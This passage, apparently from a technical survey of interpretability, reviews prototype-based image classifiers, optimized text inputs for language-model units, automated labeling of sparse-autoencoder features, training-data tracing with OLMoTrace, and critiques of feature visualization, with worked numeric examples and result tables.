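| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% |

ProtoPNet did better on the two weakest networks and worse on the other four, by at most 3.5 points. Adding the logits of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8 percent, but such a combination has up to 6,000 prototypes, which makes its decisions harder to follow.

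Later designs come closer to strong ordinary networks. Janusz and colleagues list these results for the same bird species and for 196 models of cars:

| Base network | Design | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| | ProtoPool | 85.5% | 91.6% |
| | PIP-Net | 82.0% | 86.5% |
| | ProtoQuant | 82.5% | 88.2% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Ordinary | 88.4% | 92.4% |
| | PIP-Net | 84.3% | 88.2% |
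| | ProtoQuant | 87.6% | 92.6% |
| DeiT-Small, a vision transformer | Ordinary | 86.9% | 89.9% |
| | ProtoPFormer | 84.9% | 90.1% |
| | ProtoViT | 85.4% | 91.8% |
| | ProtoQuant | 86.9% | 91.0% |

ImageNet, with its 1,000 varied classes, has been much harder for part-prototype networks. With ResNet-50, ProtoQuant reached 77.9 percent accuracy, compared with 80.9 percent for the ordinary network. With ConvNeXt-Large, it reached 82.9 percent, compared with 84.1 percent for the ordinary network.

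ProtoQuant classified birds with 87.8 percent accuracy using the full codebook, but 67.2 percent when Janusz and colleagues limited each class to its ten highest-weighted prototypes. Further training raised the limited version to 86.1 percent. Ten prototypes per class can therefore be enough after further training, but the top ten from the original network leave out much of what it relies on.

Carretero and colleagues make the stronger claim that OPAL beats the ordinary network. With ConvNeXt-Tiny, OPAL scored higher on all five of their datasets, by an average of 1.6 points. On birds, it scored 85.6 percent, compared with 84.2 percent for their ordinary network. But Janusz and colleagues report 88.4 percent for an ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny on the same dataset. With ResNet-50, Carretero and colleagues report 80.8 percent for OPAL and 72.6 percent for the ordinary network, while Janusz and colleagues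 report 84.5 percent for the ordinary network. The two groups trained their networks differently, so OPAL's advantage may depend partly on weak baselines.

OPAL's comparison with earlier designs needs similar caution. The comparison presents ConvNeXt-Tiny as the common baseline, but its 79.2 percent for ProtoPNet is the same figure that Chen and colleagues reported with ResNet-34. If the older results come from older networks, part of OPAL's lead comes from its newer base network. An older network can't explain why ProtoTree reached only 17.5 percent on 102 kinds of flowers, when every other prototype design scored above 80 percent.

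### Does this look like that?

*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of part-prototype networks, gives the usual reasons for calling ProtoPNet interpretable: the last layer is a simple weighted sum, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The design guarantees the first two. The third needs to be tested by experiment, because training only ensures that certain lists of numbers are close together.

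Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) questioned whether inputs that are close in a network's representation also seem similar to people. According to Schlinge and colleagues, Hoffmann's group found a problem with adversarial examples and compression artifacts, and wanted to raise awareness of it rather than reject these networks.

With a small change, the method described earlier can be used for an adversarial attack. The search adjusts the pixels to reduce the distance between a patch and a prototype instead of raising a logit. Reducing the squared distance from 1 to 0.1 raises the similarity from 0.69 to 2.40. A patch of sky could then match a prototype of a red head while still looking like sky.

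Compression could cause the same problem without an attacker. Suppose most photographs of one species come from a website that compresses images heavily. The compression artifacts would then help identify the species, so the separation cost would favor a prototype that responds to them. The rectangle might show a wing, and a viewer would assume that the wing's pattern caused the match.

As with nearest neighbors, a viewer may not know which likeness the match depends on. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) explains what each prototype stands for. Schlinge and colleagues describe it as a study of why a network treats a patch and a prototype as similar, including how changes to properties such as color affect the similarity. For example, if removing the color from a patch lowers its similarity from 2.40 to 0.69, the match depends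 heavily on color.

HIVE, a 2022 framework for testing visual explanations on people, raised the concern that people may trust an explanation even when the network's prediction is wrong. This risk is especially high with part-prototype networks because they display only their best matches. For each bird species, ProtoPNet compares ten prototypes with 49 image patches, making 490 comparisons, so even the wrong species is likely to have a few convincing matches.

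Schlinge and colleagues conclude that these networks are not yet reliable enough for AI-assisted decisions. They say that confirmation bias and differences in how people understand the explanations make it hard for users to guess the prediction correctly.

Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) take a more favorable view in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*. They cite user studies from *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) as evidence that people can interpret prototypes. Both views can be right, because someone may recognize a prototype as a yellow neck patch without knowing whether the network has identified the bird correctly.

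### Better localization and tests of consistency

One response to these problems is to show more accurately where a match comes from. ProtoPNet draws its rectangle as if each position in the 7 × 7 grid described only the corresponding area of the photograph. But each convolutional layer combines neighboring positions, so a patch's representation can depend on pixels well outside the rectangle. Schlinge and colleagues instead use Prototypical Relevance Propagation, which traces the similarity score back through the network to the pixels.

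One test of the highlighted area adds noise to the rest of the photograph. If the area contains everything that matters to the prototype's similarity score, the score should barely change. A fall from 4 to 3, for example, is a change of 25 percent. A second test checks whether the highlighted area moves, by measuring how much its positions before and after the noise overlap.

Janusz and colleagues report results from a benchmark that measures similar changes after small alterations to photographs of birds:

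| Design | Change in similarity | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| ProtoViT | 2.9% | 85.4% | 82.8% |
| ProtoQuant with ConvNeXt-Tiny | 6.8% | 87.9% | 86.2% |
| ProtoQuant with DeiT-Small | 0.07% | 85.2% | 84.9% |

ProtoQuant's accuracy fell least. The changes in similarity are harder to compare because the designs calculate similarity differently. ProtoQuant applies a sharp softmax to its cosine similarities. Suppose there are only two prototypes, with cosine similarities of 0.8 and 0.6, and the softmax multiplies both by 50. If the higher similarity falls by 12.5 percent, to 0.7, its softmax score falls only from 0.99995 to 0.993. Part of ProtoQuant's measured stability may therefore come from the softmax scaling.

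Researchers also measure whether a prototype keeps matching the same part of the object. One measure, consistency, compares the highlighted areas with parts, such as beaks and wings, that people have marked in the photographs. Janusz and colleagues use a related measure called purity, which is 1 if a prototype always corresponds to the same part. On test photographs, purity was 0.46 for ProtoPNet, 0.47 for ProtoQuant, 0.36 for ProtoPool and 0.14 for ProtoTree.

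PIP-Net scored 0.93, which suggests that its training on altered patches works. But it normally uses a 28 × 28 grid, which is finer than the 7 × 7 grid of the other designs. With a 7 × 7 grid and less of the network free to adapt, it scored only 0.34. Grid resolution may therefore matter as much as how the network learns its prototypes.

Schlinge and colleagues evaluated ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on four datasets using 22 measures, 13 of them new. Some measures assess whether prototypes differ from one another, how much they overlap with the background, and how many of them the network uses. One dataset has different backgrounds in training and testing, so a network that relies on backgrounds should do worse.

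Another group of tests addresses the concern about image quality. Schlinge and colleagues slightly changed each photograph's brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, added noise and blur, and applied mild JPEG compression, all at once. They then measured how much the similarities, matching positions and prediction changed.

These tests are more systematic than a few well-chosen pictures, but they have gaps. They use mild, random changes, so they don't show what a deliberate attack could do. A prototype that always matches the head may still respond to its color, its texture or something a viewer wouldn't notice. The evaluation also measures prototype quality only on the five most active prototypes for each photograph. These are the ones a user typically sees, but the others can still affect the decision.

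### How many matches settle a decision?

Soria and colleagues show why a few top matches may not explain a decision. They imagine a network that uses five prototypes to distinguish emperor penguins from royal penguins. The best-matching prototype for both images below is a royal penguin's beak.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Similarity, image A | Similarity, image B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
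| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

The network classifies image A as a royal penguin, by 115 to 47, and image B as an emperor penguin, by 137 to 115. "It has a royal beak" is equally true of both images, so it can't be a sufficient reason for either decision.

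Soria and colleagues therefore define an abductive latent explanation as a set of facts about an image's representation that guarantees the prediction. Any image for which the same facts hold must get the same class. They look for a minimal set, one from which no fact can be removed without losing the guarantee.

One way to build such an explanation is to add prototypes in order of similarity. For image A, the first is the royal beak, at 8. The other four similarities could be anywhere from 0 to 8, and some of those values would make the emperor penguin win. The second is the emperor neck patch, at 3, so the remaining three similarities can be at most 3. In the worst case for the royal penguin, the emperor beak and the belly are both at 3 and the royal crest is at 0. The royal penguin still wins by 95 to 81, so the top two matches are enough for the explanation.

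The neck patch is evidence for the emperor penguin, but the explanation still needs it because its low similarity limits how similar anything ranked below it can be.

In a follow-up, Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L₂*, applied this method to five designs trained on the 200 bird species:

| Design | Accuracy | Average number of prototypes needed |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 |
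| Design with Gaussian prototypes | 81.4% | 95 |
| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 |
| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 |
| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 |

For most of these networks, showing a person five or ten matches therefore falls far short of a guarantee, and 314 matches are too many for anyone to read. PIP-Net does best, which Soria and colleagues attribute to its few, non-negative weights, but its advantage varies with the data. On flowers, it needed 135 prototypes and ProtoPNet needed 199.

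The numbers also vary greatly between images, with a standard deviation of 218 for ProtoPNet and 38 for PIP-Net. They may be higher than necessary, because the method allows the omitted similarities to take combinations of values that no image could produce.

The positions of the prototypes rule out some of these combinations. Suppose a patch is at a distance of 1 from prototype A, and prototypes A and B are 5 apart. By the triangle inequality, the patch must be between 4 and 6 from B, so its similarity to B is between 0.03 and 0.06. The explanation therefore limits the possible similarity to B even though it doesn't mention B.

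However, these explanations list pairs of patches and prototypes, because each patch has its own distances to the prototypes. For ProtoPNet on birds, the explanations contained an average of 1,950 pairs with the triangle inequality and 1,349 with a more precise geometric method. The average computing time rose from about 1 second for the simple ranking to 214 seconds with the triangle inequality and about 41 minutes with the geometric method.

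## What can be done when the input is text?

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training, and computes everything else from these lists. Like an image classifier, it has units with activations, so a unit's prototype can be either text computed to activate it or real text that already does. Optimal text is harder to find than an optimal image because a small change to a pixel still gives a valid pixel, but a small change to an embedding usually gives a list of numbers that doesn't match any token.

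### Why gradient ascent misses real words

Suppose a unit's activation for a one-word text is 4e − e², where the word's embedding e is a single number. The vocabulary has three words, "lift", "weight" and "Tuesday", with embeddings 0, 1 and 4. Gradient ascent from "lift" ends at e = 2, where the activation is 4, but no word has that embedding.

Rounding to the nearest word gives "weight", with an activation of 3. This works well enough when an embedding is one number, but real embeddings have hundreds or thousands, and the nearest word may be far away. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, tried gradient ascent on the embeddings of a small network trained on image captions. The cosine similarity between an optimized embedding and that of the nearest real word averaged only 0.24. After rounding, the optimized inputs activated the units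 less than phrases from real captions did.

### Relaxing the choice of word

A search can instead adjust the probability of every word in the vocabulary at each position. The network then receives the average of the words' embeddings, weighted by these probabilities. Probabilities can change in small steps, so gradient ascent works again.

An average of word embeddings may still be unlike the embedding of any word. For example, an equal mix of "lift" and "Tuesday" has an embedding of 2, which gives the highest possible activation, although either word alone gives an activation of zero.

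Poerner and colleagues addressed this with the Gumbel softmax. At each step, the method adds random noise to the logarithms of the probabilities, divides the results by a number τ, and applies softmax. As τ falls, the mixture moves closer to a single word. Without the noise, for example, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.98 and 0.02 at τ = 0.1. The noise changes which word gets the highest probability, so the search tries different words instead of settling on a blend.

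The five-word texts found this way activated units more strongly than the best phrases from real captions. For a unit that predicts the word "race", the best real phrase mentioned a horse, while the optimal text contained both "horseback" and "motocycles" (the misspelling is in the network's vocabulary). From the real phrase alone, a reader would not have learned that the unit also responds to motorbike racing. The method did not transfer easily to larger models, and an attempt on BERT in the same year failed.

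### Searching over word swaps

Another approach uses real tokens throughout and uses the gradient only to suggest replacements. An algorithm called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) estimates the effect of a swap by multiplying the gradient by the change in embedding. At "lift", the gradient is 4:

| Replacement | Estimated change in activation | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| "weight" | 4 | 3 |
| "Tuesday" | 16 | 0 |

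The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and swapping a token is rarely a small change. GCG therefore uses the estimates to make a shortlist. It then runs the network on randomly chosen candidates from the shortlist and keeps the best one.

*ADAPT* tested these shortlists on sparse-autoencoder features of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. Swaps that raised the activation came almost equally often from all parts of the shortlist, but the largest gains came disproportionately from the top. The final activation also varied by chance among runs from the same starting text, and the typical gap between the best and worst runs was 20 percent of the feature's highest activation on real text.

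*ADAPT* proposes a method that first builds texts from tokens the model rates as likely, then improves several separate groups of these texts by swapping tokens. The method reached a higher activation than GCG on 70 percent of 486 features.

### Trading activation for fluency

A search for activation alone usually produces gibberish, with word fragments, stray punctuation and a mixture of languages. This is the textual counterpart of the noise in optimal images, and the usual remedy is again a prior. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, maximize

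f(t) − λ · H(t),

where f(t) is the unit's activation for the text t and λ sets the importance of fluency. H(t) is the cross-entropy. To compute it, a language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and H(t) is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. Fluent text has a low cross-entropy. Since −H(t) is the log probability of the text divided by its length, the penalty plays the same role as log p(x) did for images.

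The best λ varies from unit to unit, so Thompson and colleagues search with eight values at once, from 0.1 to 10. Their algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), works as follows:

1. Start with eight random texts of 12 tokens each.
2. For each text, use the gradient to list the 512 most promising tokens at every position.
3. Make 32 variants of each text by swapping one token at a time.
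4. For each value of λ, keep the variant with the highest objective.
5. Repeat from step 2, for 300 rounds in all. Every 30 rounds, discard all but one text to help the search escape local optima.

In one test, they looked for text after which the language model Pythia-12B would predict "dog". The score was the logit for "dog" minus the highest logit of any other token. They banned "dog" from the text itself, because the search otherwise tended to repeat it. Here are three of the results, with the objective worked out for three values of λ:

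| Text | Lead of "dog" | Cross-entropy | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your | 0.97 | 4.51 | 0.52 | −3.54 | **−44.1** |
| canine not running is shown by 1. >The | 3.24 | 5.34 | 2.71 | **−2.10** | −50.1 |
| canine reading Bh triv ('/ de> The | 4.62 | 9.84 | **3.64** | −5.22 | −93.8 |

For comparison, 12-token pieces of ordinary text have an average cross-entropy of 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1. The first text is within the normal range, and the last is far outside it. Each text is the best of the three for one value of λ, so a user who sees only one text gets a partial answer.

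Thompson and colleagues also ran EPO 60 times on a single neuron. Nearly all the texts with an activation above 5 contained a phrase such as "for example", "i.e." or "so if". The Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple" also activated the neuron. Some texts combined phrases, as in "ie for example", which suggests that the neuron adds up evidence from several of them. This would rarely be visible in real text, because people normally use one such phrase at a time.

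Many unrelated texts also activated the neuron at levels below 5, so "example neuron" describes only its highest activations. The highest activation found varied from 2.4 to 10.2 across runs, so a single run could have missed the pattern.

At a cross-entropy of 4, the optimal texts activated this neuron by 1 to 1.5 more than the best passages from 500 million tokens of real text. But when Thompson and colleagues tried to maximize random combinations of activations and required a cross-entropy below 6, the best passages from 100 million tokens of real text did slightly better than EPO. EPO's advantage in that test therefore came from text that people would be unlikely to write.

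*ContextBench* (2025) tries to make the text more fluent by adding other models to EPO. In one version, a language model suggests variations. In another, the search keeps the tokens with the highest activations and a second model rewrites the text around them. As with an image generator, some of what the reader sees then comes from the second model.

It isn't clear that a fluency penalty makes optimal text easier to understand. In *ADAPT*, three raters judged how clearly the texts showed the patterns of 60 features. GCG's texts got nearly the same ratings with the penalty as without it. Texts with higher activations tended to get higher ratings, and stronger penalties lowered the activation. But the raters had a description of each feature and real passages that activated it. Someone trying to discover an unknown pattern might benefit more from fluent text.

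### Labeling features from real passages

Most researchers start from real text instead. One run of the model over a large collection finds the passages that most activate each unit, while EPO takes about 200 seconds for a single unit. Today researchers usually study the features of sparse autoencoders. *DECODE* (2026) gives two simple examples. A feature active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" represents mathematics, and one active on "freind" and "adress" represents typos.

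An autoencoder typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, too many to label by hand, so researchers have a language model write the labels. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a procedure that takes a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text and finds the 20 fragments that activate a feature most. GPT-4 receives five of these and writes a label. Another model then uses the label to predict the feature's activations on five other top fragments and five random ones.

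A label based only on top passages can depend heavily on the collection they come from. The top sentences for the BERT neuron described earlier concerned songs, dates or characters taking out objects, depending on the collection. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an "interpretability illusion". They found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across their four collections.

They suggest three causes. First, each collection occupies its own region of BERT's representations, and a linear classifier could identify with high accuracy which collection a sentence came from. Second, BERT represents similar sentences close together, so the top sentences at the edge of one region tend to share a theme, but the edge of another region contains different sentences. Third, people differ in how readily they see patterns. One annotator found patterns in 56 percent of cases, while another found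 an average of 1.6 patterns per case.

Some neurons had a meaning that held across collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether particular words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 23 to 30 percent of neuron–word pairs within a single collection, but for only 1.9 percent in all four. A pattern in one collection is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has a consistent meaning.

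### Sampling the whole range and testing the label

One response is to give the labeling model passages from the whole range of activations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) used 40 passages per feature, at an estimated cost of $200 per million features. Labels based only on the passages that activated a feature most strongly were concise and specific but often failed to cover weaker activations. Sampling evenly from ten activation levels sometimes produced labels too broad to be useful.

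Recent work often combines top-activating passages with passages from across the activation range. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top passages and five from each quarter of the range. Weakly activating passages remain difficult, though. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) reports that accuracy falls as activations weaken, most sharply for features that are hard to interpret.

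The other response is to treat the label as a prediction and test it on new text. In the detection test that Paulo and colleagues introduced, a model uses the label to predict which passages activate the feature. In their fuzzing test, it predicts whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. A label that identifies the right words but not their context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

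*Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent* (2025) searches for the label that best predicts a feature's activations. It represents the label as probabilities over tokens and adjusts them by gradient descent to improve the predictions.

A label can pass a detection test and still be too broad. Suppose a feature responds only to code in the programming language Dart and is labeled "web development". The label would separate the Dart passages from random text, but most new text about web development wouldn't activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a similar case. Text written from a label about web development didn't activate the feature, while text written from a narrower label, which named Dart and some of its components, activated it strongly.

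*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) found eight features in its sample that had label scores above 0.9 but never responded to text written to activate them. Three of these may have failed to respond because the new text had no context before the relevant words.

Broad labels also fail to distinguish between features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined 722 features that people had labeled and found only 235 different labels. The label "plural nouns" described 101 features, although the annotators' notes distinguished some of them by context, such as algebra or science. A harder test of a label would use passages that activate a similar feature but not the one in question. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* includes such passages.

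Some systems use test results to improve the label. *SAGE* (2025) tests and refines several possible explanations for each feature, which helps when a feature responds to more than one pattern. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) generates texts that should activate a feature, texts that shouldn't, and borderline cases, then revises the label when predictions fail. By default, it uses 24 test texts and a target accuracy of 80 percent.

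The test scores have their own version of the BERT problem. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how consistently tests score the same features when one part of the procedure changes. A value of 1 means that the differences between features stay the same, and a value near 0 means that they are lost in the variation. These are the results for detection, which was the most stable of the four tests they compared:

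| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Random choice of passages | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Model that writes the label | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording of the label | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Some variation between collections is legitimate, because a feature specific to computer code should score differently on an encyclopedia. But van der Ben and colleagues also found that the scores of individual features were unstable between two collections of general web text. This instability doesn't show in the average over all features, which hardly changed. For Pythia-160M, the mean detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 on all four collections.

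Low values mean that a single test is a poor basis for picking the most interpretable features. They don't show that any particular label is wrong, because they can also arise when the features' true scores are close together.

### Tracing a model's output to its training text

For a particular response, the natural question is which training text it resembles. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a system that answers this for the OLMo language models, whose training data is public. It searches 3.2 billion documents, containing 4.6 trillion tokens, for exact matches with the response:

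1. Find the longest stretches of the response that appear word for word in the training data. A stretch can't run past the end of a sentence.
2. Keep the most distinctive ones, up to 5 percent of the number of tokens in the response.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. Merge overlapping stretches and passages from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how well their words match the user's question and the whole response.

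The first step is fast because it uses an index prepared in advance. The index lists every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. The computer can then find any phrase by halving the list about 40 times. If the full phrase doesn't appear, the longest match is next to where the phrase would be in the list. For responses averaging 458 tokens, the search and retrieval took an average of 4.46 seconds.

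The system measures how distinctive a stretch of text is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens in the training data. If "of" makes up 3 percent of tokens and "the" 5 percent, "of the" scores 0.0015. A phrase of two rare words scores far lower, so the system is more likely to keep it.

Many matches are still irrelevant. GPT-4o rated the top-ranked document as relevant for only 63 percent of 98 responses, and its ratings mostly agreed with a human expert's.

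Even a relevant match doesn't show that the document caused the response. In one example, an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the system retrieved ten documents with the same words. Removing any one of them from training would leave the other nine, along with any that state the fact in different words. In another example, a calculation in a correct answer to a competition problem matched a training document exactly. But a model that had learned the general method could write the same line without training on that document.

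The true source may also have no long match with the output. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name breaks up the match, leaving short fragments that many documents contain. OLMoTrace had an advantage over a competing method on snippets of 7 tokens, but it ranked the true source much lower than that method did on snippets longer than 15 tokens.

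Liu and colleagues warn users not to interpret the retrieved documents as causes of the response or as evidence for it. Elsewhere in the paper, they justify the method by assuming that documents with the same wording probably influenced the response. That is a reasonable guess, but exact matching can't test it.

Removing documents and retraining the model directly tests whether they influenced its output. *DATE-LM* (2025) ran this test with false facts planted in the training data, for example by replacing "Italy" with "Canada". It removed the ten highest-ranked examples for each altered subject, then retrained the model. The retrained model repeated the false facts less often when the rankings came from methods designed to estimate influence than when they came from simpler baselines. Liu and colleagues think one such method, influence functions, takes too much computation to use on trillions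 of tokens.

Comparing representations instead of exact words can find passages that express the same idea in different words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) takes this approach but claims only "similarity not causation", because influence concerns what would happen after retraining. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that any single kind of method may give an incomplete view, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports their preferred claim about the training data.

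## Do optimal inputs show how a network treats real data?

Knowing which input activates a unit most may reveal little about how the unit responds to other inputs, including all the real data.

Suppose two units each receive a single number x, which is between 0 and 1 for all real data. Within that range, one unit computes f(x) = x and the other computes g(x) = 1 − x. Above 1, both activations rise to a peak at x = 5 and then fall.

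| Input x | f(x) | g(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 5 (the peak) | 5 | 5 |

Both units have the same optimal input, 5, and the same activation there. On real data, though, f rises wherever g falls. Someone who saw only the optimal input would conclude that both units respond to large numbers, which is wrong for g on every real example.

The unit g is simple enough that two hidden neurons can compute it up to the peak. One computes 1 − x and the other 1.25(x − 1), and each replaces negative values with zero.

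The training data would show the difference, because the best-fitting training example is near 1 for f and near 0 for g. A search that started from a real example would also show it, ending at 5 for f and at 0 for g, but searches usually start from random noise.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024; first posted in 2023) proposed a way to check whether optimal inputs for real networks have this problem. If an optimal input for "cat" shows what a network uses to recognize cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do, in earlier layers as well as the last.

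They tested this on Inception-V1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet, and computed the optimal inputs with the method from *Feature Visualization*. They used class logits because it is clear what each one should respond to. A full comparison would have taken about 1,800 years of computing time, so they picked ten classes at random and computed ten optimal inputs for each.

To compare two images at a given layer, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the activations. The correlation is 1 if the layer's activations rank in the same order for both images, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Only the order matters, so activations of 9, 4, 1 and 0 have a correlation of 1 with activations of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

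To make the correlations easier to interpret, Geirhos and colleagues rescaled them so that the average correlation between photographs of the same class is 1 and the average between photographs of different classes is 0. For example, if these averages were originally 0.5 and 0.4, an optimal input with a correlation of 0.42 would score 0.2.

Throughout the first two thirds of the network, the optimal inputs scored close to 0. At those layers, an optimal input for "cat" was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of an airplane is. The score rose only in the last third. Some rise near the end was likely anyway, because the search had deliberately raised the class's logit.

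Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these images do not explain how networks process natural images. They accept that an optimal input may differ from photographs in simple features such as edges and colors. But the similarity was also low in middle layers, where those differences should matter less because units are supposed to respond to parts of objects.

The conclusion is still broader than the experiment, which covered one network, one method and only class logits. An optimal input could also show the right feature in an unusual form. A line drawing of a cat may activate different early units than a photograph does, but still correctly show that the network responds to pointed ears.

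Another possible explanation is that networks treat all unusual images differently, whether or not a search produced them. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues calculated new baselines from two other collections of photographs, one of which contains none of the network's 1,000 classes. Through most of the network, photographs of the same class from these collections were still much more similar to each other than optimal inputs were to ordinary photographs. However, both photographs in each pair came from the same collection, so the test doesn't show how similar unusual photographs are to ordinary ones.

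An optimal input could also pass the check and still mislead. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. If a unit responds only to grass but its optimal input shows a realistic cow in a meadow, the image will pass, and a viewer will wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows. A strong prior could easily produce such an image.

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its optimal inputs no longer match its behavior on real images. They therefore advise against relying on optimal inputs to audit a network that someone else trained. For other networks, they recommend looking at real examples alongside optimal inputs, and using optimal inputs to form hypotheses rather than to confirm them.

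### What a peak leaves open

In the example with f and g, the problem came from a peak far outside the real data. A search restricted to inputs between 0 and 1 would give 1 for f and 0 for g, which distinguishes the two units. But Geirhos and colleagues proved that an optimal input can be uninformative even when it lies among the real data.

They treat understanding a unit as being able to predict its activation for a new input. In their setting, a person knows which inputs give the highest and lowest activations and what those activations are, which is more than most users of optimal inputs know.

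Consider two new units, P and Q, whose inputs and activations all lie between 0 and 1:

- P stays at 0 until x = 0.5, then rises steadily to 1 at x = 1.
- Q rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 0.5, then stays there.

Units P and Q both have their lowest activation at x = 0 and their highest at x = 1, so the person has the same information about each. But at x = 0.5, P's activation is 0 and Q's is 1. A guess of 0.5 is off by 0.5 for both units, and any other guess is further off for one of them.

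The theorem generalizes this. Someone who always guesses halfway between the lowest and highest activations will never be off by more than half the range. No rule for predicting activations from the known inputs and activations can guarantee a better result. For any such rule and any unit, there is a unit of the same general kind, with the same highest and lowest points, for which the rule is off by at least half the range on some input.

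Asking an easier question doesn't help. For example, if we ask whether the activation for a new input x = 0.5 is closer to the highest or the lowest value, any answer is wrong for one of P and Q.

Better guarantees require knowing more about the unit in advance. Geirhos and colleagues worked through a series of assumptions:

| What the person knows about the unit | Can they reliably predict its activation, at least approximately? | Can they reliably tell whether it is closer to the highest or lowest value? |
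|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It belongs to a neural network, trained or untrained | No | No |
| Its activation cannot change faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
| It is made of straight-line pieces | No | No |
| It only ever rises, or only ever falls | No | No |
| It is convex, meaning that its graph never bends downward | No | No |
| It is linear, with several input numbers | No | No |
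| It is linear, with one input number | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

Assuming a limit on the rate of change can help. Suppose a unit's activation goes from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and can never rise by more than 1 per unit of x. Then the graph must be a straight line, so the person knows the activation everywhere. If the limit is 2, both P and Q are possible again.

It may seem odd that the guarantee fails for a linear unit with several inputs, since the optimal input described the linear dumbbell classifier so well. The difference lies in the penalty. Suppose the amounts of metal (a) and bare arm (b) are each between 0 and 1, and consider these two units:

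| Photograph (a, b) | 0.1 + 0.9a − 0.1b | 0.9 + 0.1a − 0.9b |
|---|---|---|
| Metal only (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Arm only (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Both (1, 1) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Neither (0, 0) | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Both units have their highest activation for metal without an arm and their lowest for an arm without metal. But the unit in the middle column mostly detects metal, while the one on the right mostly detects the absence of an arm, so their activations are nearly opposite for a photograph of someone holding a dumbbell.

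Subtracting half the squared length of (a, b) from the activation gives the two units different optimal inputs, (0.9, 0) for the metal detector and (0.1, 0) for the other unit. If a and b could take any value, including negative ones, the optimal inputs would be (0.9, −0.1) and (0.1, −0.9), which are the units' weights. Geirhos and colleagues mention that a penalty could make linear units predictable in this way. The same penalty doesn't guarantee this for deep networks, because they aren't linear.

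The theorem's practical importance depends on how often trained networks contain units like P and Q. The proof shows only that misleading units exist. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but they do not establish how often training produces them.

The theorem also extends to the training examples that activate a unit most. These examples would pass the sanity check, since they are real photographs, but two units can have the same top examples and still behave differently on the rest of the training data.

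### Does a more natural image answer the criticism?

Tagade and Rumbelow designed the method in *Prototype Generation* partly in response to this criticism. They chose simple priors to keep activations close to those that real photographs produce, and tested the resulting prototypes on 11 randomly chosen classes.

They changed the comparison slightly. Geirhos and colleagues compared images in pairs, whereas Tagade and Rumbelow compared each image with the average activations of 100 photographs from the class. These are the correlations, averaged over all layers:

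| Compared with the class average | ResNet-18 | InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photographs of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
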